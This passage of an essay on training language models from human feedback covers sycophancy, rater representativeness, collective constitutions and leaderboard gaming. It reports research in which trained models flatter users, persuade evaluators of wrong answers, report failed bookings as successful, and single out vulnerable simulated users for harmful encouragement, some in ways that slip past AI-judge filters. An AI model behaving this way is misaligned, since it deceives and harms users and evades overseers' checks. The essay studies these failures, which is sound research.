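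Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will prefer the reply that repeats it. They haven't tested this, and the question remains open. If they are right, it counts against the argument from local knowledge. The tenant is the only person who knows that the landlord is her uncle, but she is also the person most likely to reward a letter that repeats her mistake about the law.

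### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described the best-known case of sycophancy in two posts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

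The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

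OpenAI published that early assessment a week after the release, without figures. It didn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much of the problem that data caused. It also didn't explain whether its primary signal came from people or machines.

OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the problem. Automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and in a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new version. But the trial measured approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had just trained on approval was likely to do well on those measures. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. No test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval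 over the experts' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI spent two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

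Human feedback contributed to the problem but also exposed it, so the problem alone is not enough reason to abandon human feedback. The expert testers had talked to the model at length and knew OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, so they could notice a fault that thumbs-up ratings could not record.

### What flattery does to the user

The people in OpenAI's trial probably did like the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants who used a sycophantic model rated its replies higher for quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became significantly less willing to take steps to repair a conflict with someone. This may be because the model's replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often, though the analysis was exploratory.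 The paper argues that almost anyone can be susceptible, including people who aren't especially vulnerable or new to the technology.

In the tenant's case, the person left out of the conversation is her uncle. The letter that leaves her worse off gets the thumbs-up, and collecting more ratings of this kind would only reinforce the reward model's error. The experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what they did, so the harm to actual relationships could be smaller.

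*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer also became more sycophantic. The instructions for making replies warmer required all factual details and technical accuracy to stay unchanged, so the warmth of the examples, rather than new errors in them, seems to have caused the problem. Perhaps warmth and agreement occur together so often in human writing that a model which learns one also learns the other. Raters who reward a kind tone could then make a model somewhat less accurate, even if they never reward a false statement.

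### Convincing without being correct

People may also approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this worse. It compared the answers people approved with the known correct answers on two tasks.

In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the code and write their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and each judged outputs from before and after training without knowing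 which was which.

| Task | Reward in training | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

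The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

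This is strong evidence against using quick human verdicts as a reward, but weaker evidence against human feedback in general. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for the programming task, so the reward came entirely from a program that imitated the students' habit of trying a couple of simple tests. This automatic check produced a policy that misled people. Models trained on true correctness got more answers right, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. For the reading questions, "true correctness" meant the verdict of three to five people who had read the passage with no time limit, which is also human feedback, though too slow and expensive to use on every reply.

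The models had only 7 billion parameters, and these percentages won't apply to current assistants. The time limits seem generous, since few users will spend three minutes checking a reply against its source, and hardly any will do it for a letter.

### Users who are easier to win over

A policy trained on approval can also learn that different people approve of different things. This is useful when one user likes short answers, but dangerous when another will give a thumbs-up for being encouraged to do something that will hurt them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined the dangerous case with simulated users.

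The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. It held four kinds of conversations: talking through a personal problem, booking something such as a flight, deciding whether to try something harmful, and discussing politics. Another model simulated the users and their ratings. After each round, the researchers trained Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process.

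When every simulated user was easy to win over, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The model encouraged self-destructive plans. It also reported failed bookings as successful, because users couldn't see the booking system and gave the model low ratings when it admitted an error. Kongsilp later found the same weakness in simulated customer service.

When only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while it continued to treat the other 98% appropriately. A developer who looked at average ratings, or read a random sample of conversations, would probably conclude that the assistant was behaving well. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change too, rating the trained models no worse than the original. The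 2% was an assumption of the experiment, not an estimate, but in a service with 500 million weekly users it would mean ten million people.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, and both did less than they had hoped. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having an AI judge remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judge let through.

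The users were all simulated, and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to identify by writing gullibility or dependence into their descriptions. Real vulnerability is harder to spot, although people tell chat assistants a lot about themselves. The experiment shows that a small group of users with unusual reactions can shape how a policy behaves towards that group, and averaging over more users won't prevent it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

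### Where sycophancy begins

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the sycophancy is present before models are trained on approval. Both measured sycophancy in open models at different stages of training, using whatever copies the developers had released.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests of sycophancy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushes back. The second measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often its replies about personal matters validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

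| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
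| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. In personal advice, almost all of the increase in sycophancy came from fine-tuning on example replies. That stage also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

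Approval may have shaped the example replies too, however. Stronger models wrote many of them, and those models had been through preference training, so they could have passed on a tendency to flatter. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also measured how strongly training text activates a pattern inside each model that is associated with sycophancy. In all three model families, the chosen replies in the preference data activated it more on average than the rejected ones. That fits the earlier finding that raters slightly favour agreement. Averages that stay level don't contradict Shapira and colleagues either, since an increase on some prompts can cancel a decrease on others.

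In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They compared 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt contained a claim about the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already shifted towards the claim, and shifted more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources.

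The other behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. The pretrained models largely kept their answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This tendency was already present after fine-tuning on example replies. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so it seems to depend more on the particular data and methods than on whether preferences are used.

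Yao and colleagues also found that training after pretraining makes models hold their answers much more firmly. A claim in the prompt then changes fewer answers, although it shifts the model's probabilities about as much as before. Firmness makes wrong answers just as hard to change as right ones, so a model that rarely changes its answers isn't necessarily more honest.

Most of the models in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Yao and colleagues tested how claims in the prompt affect models with up to 72 billion parameters and found much the same pattern. But how a leading assistant behaves today depends on training data and rewards that its developer hasn't released.

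### Whether machine-made rewards escape

Shapira and colleagues take their result as support for replacing annotators' preferences with explicit rules or supervision by models. The argument is sound for replies that a program can check completely, such as sums, because flattery can't affect the check. The usual risk remains that the policy will exploit flaws in the check.

The last column of the table above shows a problem with using verifiable rewards for conversation. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used these rewards in their final training stage, and sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons across the three tests, mostly by small amounts. The one large rise was in OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions, which went up by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 points in preference training. The cause isn't clear, and one large rise in one model doesn't establish a general pattern. But rewarding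 correct sums does nothing to discourage a model from agreeing with users about politics, so existing sycophancy can survive this stage and apparently grow.

AI judges are a less certain way to avoid flattery. The judge reads the same conversation as a human rater, including the user's mistaken claim, and every pretrained model that Yao and colleagues tested gave such claims some weight. An AI judge built on one of those models may do the same unless its instructions or its own training correct for it. Constitutional AI had a similar problem, since its policy began to reassure people indiscriminately when trained too much. But the researchers could respond by rewriting some of the judge's principles. That is much easier than retraining a crowd of raters, so AI judges have a real advantage if someone notices the flattery.

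Training on approval from simulated users can cause the same problem. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, all the users who approved of the harmful replies were simulated, so the training was autonomous by any reasonable definition. It produced worse sycophancy than real crowdworkers' feedback did in any of the studies above, because the simulated users had been built to reward it. The problem comes from making approval the target, whether that approval comes from a person or a model.

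### Better questions and later answers

Developers who want to keep using human feedback can ask people for something other than approval. Even with a reward model that is already trained, a small change in the question can have a measurable effect. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. When selecting the best reply from a batch, the reward model consistently picked less sycophantic replies with this exchange than without it.

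On the hardest misconceptions, when the unaltered reward model selected from 4,096 replies generated by a deliberately sycophantic model, it selected a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the replies was truthful.

With human raters, the equivalent would be to ask "Is anything in this letter false?" before "Which letter do you prefer?", and to give them time and sources. The results from unhurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggest that this would help. A developer could also get better ratings by asking each rater about the part they know. Someone who doesn't share the tenant's belief about the law is more likely to catch the error, while the tenant can better judge whether the tone suits her uncle.

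Approval is also less informative than other feedback users can give. A model can learn what to change from "Softer please, he's family", but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked the legal content, the tone or the compliment. Human feedback also includes how much of an assistant's code programmers keep. Flattery can still influence these kinds of feedback, but less than it influences approval.

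The other option is to ask for the rating later. A tenant who rates the letter after her landlord has replied can take the reply into account. If the invented rule about 24 hours got her into trouble, she is unlikely to give the letter a thumbs-up. OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction rests on this idea. For the same reason, humans& wants to ask users days later whether they still feel good about a conversation.

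Delaying the rating helps only if the consequences arrive first and the user connects them with the advice. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the answer, and rated the assistant afterwards. The researchers had arranged for the users to enjoy the experience at first, so the ratings were good, and training produced an assistant that made the harmful choice much more likely. They call that setup unrealistic, and it was, but many bad decisions do feel fine for a while. The harms of smoking, for example, can take decades to appear, so a rating that reflected them would come too late to be used in training.

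Even a patient user sees only what followed from the answer they received. Suppose the flattering letter gets the boiler repaired, but the uncle stops speaking to his niece. A month later she may feel that she was right to stand up to him, and rate the assistant highly. She can't know that a gentler letter would have got the same repair and kept her on good terms with her uncle.

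## Whose preferences the model learns

Even if raters had plenty of time, good sources and no weakness for flattery, a reward fitted to their judgments would still express the tastes of particular people. Some supporters of human feedback see this as an advantage. They argue that an assistant trained on people's judgments is politically legitimate because it reflects the people it serves. Legitimacy here means that users who dislike the assistant's behaviour could still accept how its developers chose it. This argument holds only if the raters resemble the users and training preserves their disagreements.

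### How pooling settles a disagreement

Imagine that 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want long ones, that nobody ever wavers, and that the raters are a perfect sample of the users. Each rater compares a brief reply with an equally good long one, so the brief reply wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of brief replies. If the model wrote both kinds equally often before training, the optimal policy's share of brief replies is

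exp(0.41/β) / (exp(0.41/β) + 1)

When β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the share is about 98%. The trained model serves almost no one in the minority, even though the raters represented everyone.

Raising β to 1 lowers the share of brief replies to 60%, which looks fairer but gives more users the kind of reply they don't prefer. The policy has no information about who is asking, so it gives every user a brief reply 60% of the time.

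| Policy | Users who want brief replies get them | Users who want long replies get them | All users get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Policy that knows each user's taste | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A compromise doesn't emerge either. If both groups rank a medium-length reply second, the brief one still beats it 60 to 40.

The formula treats all disagreement as chance. Two firmly opposed camps produce the same data as a crowd of people who are all nearly indifferent. The data also don't show how strongly people feel. The count is 60 to 40 even if long replies only mildly annoy the majority, while someone in the minority can't follow a repair without every step spelled out.

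Length is an easy case, because a user can ask for a longer reply, and developers can tell the model what they know about her, as persona-based rewards do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder case, in which someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but the message doesn't indicate which.

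### Who the raters are

The raters used in practice are far from a perfect sample. About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which researchers still use widely. That is an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons per person.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to record who was rating the models' answers. It covers 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with the models, some about anything they liked, some about their values, and some about a subject that divides their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".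 Every rating is linked to an anonymous profile, so other researchers can see which people disagree. The sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study, the ranking of the models depended on which participants were counted. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Claude 2 did well in open conversation and poorly on controversial topics, while a small open model called Zephyr did the reverse. Some of these shifts are probably noise. Samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings, and Ghafouri and colleagues later found that many PRISM raters scored near-identical exchanges quite differently.

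Kirk and colleagues then ran simulations in which randomly drawn panels of people each chose the model they rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller panels more often picked a model that suited the population worse. All-male panels did worse for the US population as a whole than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to do slightly better for the US population on average than representative ones, but non-white people were worse off, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

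No choice of panel could have pleased most people. Participants in the US preferred even the most popular model just 45% of the time when they saw it next to three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected from chance, and in the other 55% of cases they may have liked a rival only slightly more. But Kirk and colleagues are right that one model shouldn't be expected to satisfy everyone.

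The survey also complicates the political claim, because many people apparently want an assistant that gets things right and don't much mind whether it shares their outlook. Participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI model out of 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with their own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely around the middle.

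### Choosing from replies that are all alike

A varied group of raters helps little if the replies they compare express the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four replies to each of 20 everyday requests, and the researchers had selected three of the four to express different values. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

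People in every country were spread widely across both scales, with most near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional replies.

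The comparison probably exaggerates how much people vary. Each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices, while a model's score averages many more replies, so chance spreads people's scores out more. But chance can't explain why the models' scores fall to one side of people's. GPT-4o rated the models' replies on the scales, and its ratings matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

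Raters can only choose among the replies a model generates, which limits the preferences it can learn from them. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one that expressed traditional values. Drawing the replies more randomly didn't reliably help. Asking one model to write all four together, so that they "represent diverse values", raised the figure to 60%.

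The team then tested whether a model could learn a minority taste from such data. An AI judge labelled pairs of replies as a person with a particular outlook would, and the team trained models on the labels. When the replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained model expressed that outlook hardly more than before. With the deliberately varied replies, the fine-tuned models beat the original on that outlook in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Developers who recruit raters from more countries therefore also need to give them varied replies to compare.

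The team used varied replies to build Community Alignment, which it describes as the largest open multilingual dataset of human preferences.

| | Anthropic's data (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

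At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets developers distinguish a 60–40 split from one person's unusual opinion. The training experiments used machine-generated labels, so they don't show how much these human judgments improve an assistant. The judgments also come from only five countries, and even good sampling within them may not capture preferences elsewhere.

### Whether AI judges narrow the range further

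Thinking Machines Lab argues that machine-made rewards make assistants more uniform, since each new model learns from its predecessor and is "judged by its parent's tastes". This is plausible, but the figure of 41% doesn't test it, because Zhang and colleagues compared models with people, not AI judges with human raters. Human feedback had probably helped to shape many of those models too, and if so, it had not kept their range wide.

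In the example about length, suppose an AI judge prefers the brief reply 95% of the time, while 60% of people prefer it. With β at 1, the policy trained on the judge's labels writes brief replies 95% of the time, and the policy trained on people's labels does so 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the figures are almost 100% and 98%. A judge with more uniform preferences narrows the policy further, but when the penalty is weak, pooled human ratings narrow it nearly as much.

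Human ratings keep one advantage over a single judge's labels. If developers record who gave each rating, they can later separate the camps and train a model that adapts to each. A single judge's labels reflect only one point of view, so developers can't recover minority views from them. They could prompt the judge to take several points of view in turn. Zhang and colleagues' judge did this fairly well, agreeing with hand labels on 86% of test pairs for secular against traditional values and 78% for self-expression against security. This suggests that the models can represent other outlooks but don't use them by default. Even so, about a fifth of the labels on the second scale would misrepresent the people they stand for.

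*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) compared an AI judge with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and agreed with people about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A judge can therefore have high average agreement with people but disagree with them more often on the subjects where cultures differ most. The study didn't train a policy on either set of rankings, so it doesn't show which would give a policy a wider range of responses.

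### Principles chosen by vote

The autonomous alternative is to write down what the assistant should do and have an AI apply those instructions. Its weakness is that a few employees usually write them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried having the public write them instead (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, and screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. On Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's, the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

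A simple count would have let the larger camp win, so the team scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*. Software sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and two emerged, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score is

share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 79% support overall but scores only 0.48. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group. If the two groups were the people in our example who prefer brief answers and those who prefer long ones, neither preference would qualify, but "The AI should match the length the user asks for" might.

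*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is a little unfair, because the scoring gives the smaller group a veto. But it holds for minorities that the sorting doesn't detect. If one person in ten in each group has the same need, everyone else can outvote them.

The researchers reworded the surviving statements as instructions to a judge, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic was using for Claude. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the assistant should do than what it should avoid. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so raters still influenced both models.

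| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with an especially large drop for disability. Raters found it slightly less harmless, but the difference was barely significant. It was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to losing about 53% of comparisons. Public input therefore did little damage and may have helped, at least with a 2023 model and American voters.

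On a test built from opinion polls, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a view, in line with the principles on impartiality. A representative sample of people had asked for an assistant that doesn't share political opinions. Training on the same people's ratings of political answers might have produced one that repeated their opinions, so "reflecting the people it serves" can mean either behaving as they ask or repeating their views, and the two can be incompatible.

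Researchers decided where to set the cut-off, which statements to merge and how to reword them, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

### The rulebooks in use now

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most of the old guidance on style, and that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change. These defaults handle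 the disagreement over length better than a pooled reward does, because people in the minority can get the length they prefer by asking for it.

The public has no vote on the Spec but can comment on it in several ways, and OpenAI invites people to say where they disagree with the balance it strikes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, and that public feedback has led to many revisions. OpenAI adopted some proposals from its 2025 survey, deferred others, and set some aside as wrong in principle or impractical. It didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It also said that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public input is to change it.

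In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's old constitution, a list of separate principles, with one that explains the reasons behind them. It did so because it expects a model that understands the reasons to cope better with unfamiliar situations. *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the final authority on how Claude should behave. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible replies, and the results help train later versions. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models, but mentions no public vote like the one it had previously helped run. It does study what users want from AI. Nearly 81,000 took part in one project, and *Societal Impacts*, its page about that research, says the findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour.

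Anthropic writes Claude's constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI writes its equivalent mainly for human readers. Yuval Shany, a law professor, thinks this makes Anthropic's text harder for the public to use. He argues in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if the company considers the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version for ordinary readers.

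Publishing a rule doesn't settle how an AI will apply it. OpenAI gives the example of a line in its Spec saying that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different models could interpret that line differently and rank the same replies in different orders. In March 2026 the company released tests that check its models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and it admits that the models don't yet fully comply.

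### What a click carries and what a rule allows

People's judgments contain considerations that nobody would think to put in a rule. One Community Alignment rater preferred a piece of parenting advice partly because it allowed for each child developing at their own pace. In OpenAI's survey, a researcher who read participants' explanations inferred that they would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated system that looked for patterns in the same data missed this. In both cases the useful information was in the written reason and would have been lost if people had only chosen between two replies.

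People can argue with a published rule. Within a week of the new Model Spec, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had compared it with the old one line by line. He complained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. Nobody could do the same with a reward model fitted to 233,319 comparisons. A user who felt badly treated couldn't identify the rating responsible, and the people who gave the ratings couldn't say what they had jointly decided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the same point in contrasting written principles with "opaque choices by crowdworkers".

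The political case for human feedback is therefore weaker than the practical one. Ratings are good evidence of what some people want, but users never agreed to have raters represent them. Kirk and colleagues write that effective participation "requires being asked and being heard". Paid raters are asked, but pooling their ratings may erase their answers. Written principles offer a better route to legitimacy because a critic can show exactly which sentence is wrong. So far this advantage is mostly theoretical, since at both companies the critic has no power to change that sentence.

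## How to tell which training served users better

A developer who has trained one assistant on people's judgments and another on a machine's still has to find out which serves users better. There are four common measures, and each favors some kinds of training over others.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI-judge benchmark | A language model's verdict on replies to a fixed set of prompts | Training on a similar judge; replies that look complete |
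| Preference votes | Which of two replies people like better at the time | Training on human preferences; length, warmth and flattery |
| Task success with real users | Whether people get something right with the assistant's help, and how fast | Assistants that ask for missing facts and make the main point hard to overlook |
| Effects over weeks or months | What users have learned, finished or come to regret | Training on outcomes; advice that is unwelcome at first |

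A handsome letter that quotes an invented rule about boilers could easily win on the first two and lose on the others.

Benchmarks with an AI judge are quick and inexpensive, and much of their credibility comes from their agreement with human votes. ArenaHard's results have a correlation of 98.6% with the ratings on Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and WildBench's results also track those ratings closely. But those correlations were measured across models of very different ability, so they don't show that a benchmark can separate two assistants that started as the same model and differ only in who judged their replies during training.

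### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Anyone can type a prompt into Arena, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as developers do to train a reward model, except that each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single reply:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 17 points means that A should win 52.4% of the votes. A lead of 38 points means 55%, and a lead of 100 means 64%. The formula accounts for each opponent's strength, and it can rank two models that have never been compared directly if a chain of other comparisons links them. It also assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample.

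Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rankings weren't fair. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models are on the site. They found that Arena let companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

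Publishing only the best score gives a company an advantage even if all the versions it tested are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from that error. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

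The size of the advantage is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena points out that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. I find Arena's figure more believable as an estimate of the gain from luck alone, since more votes mean smaller errors.

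Real versions differ, though, and new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' preferences. Two candidates for another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Helping companies find their best model is good, as Arena says, if the model that wins the most votes is also the one that helps people most. Llama 4 is a reason to doubt this. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version separately.

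Companies also receive the prompts that people send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test the data's effect, they fine-tuned a model on a fixed number of examples and raised the share from Arena from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena replied that the result doesn't show that a company could double its win rate on the site itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human votes. Even so, a model can evidently get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without getting much better in general.

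### Length and charm

Voters like long answers here as well. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula, so that the chance of winning depends on the gap in the models' strength plus a weight times

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The measure divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so an answer of 40 words against one of 20 scores 0.33, while 520 words against 500 scores only 0.02. Differences in headings, lists and bold type were scored the same way. With these terms in the formula, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and length had a far larger effect than formatting.

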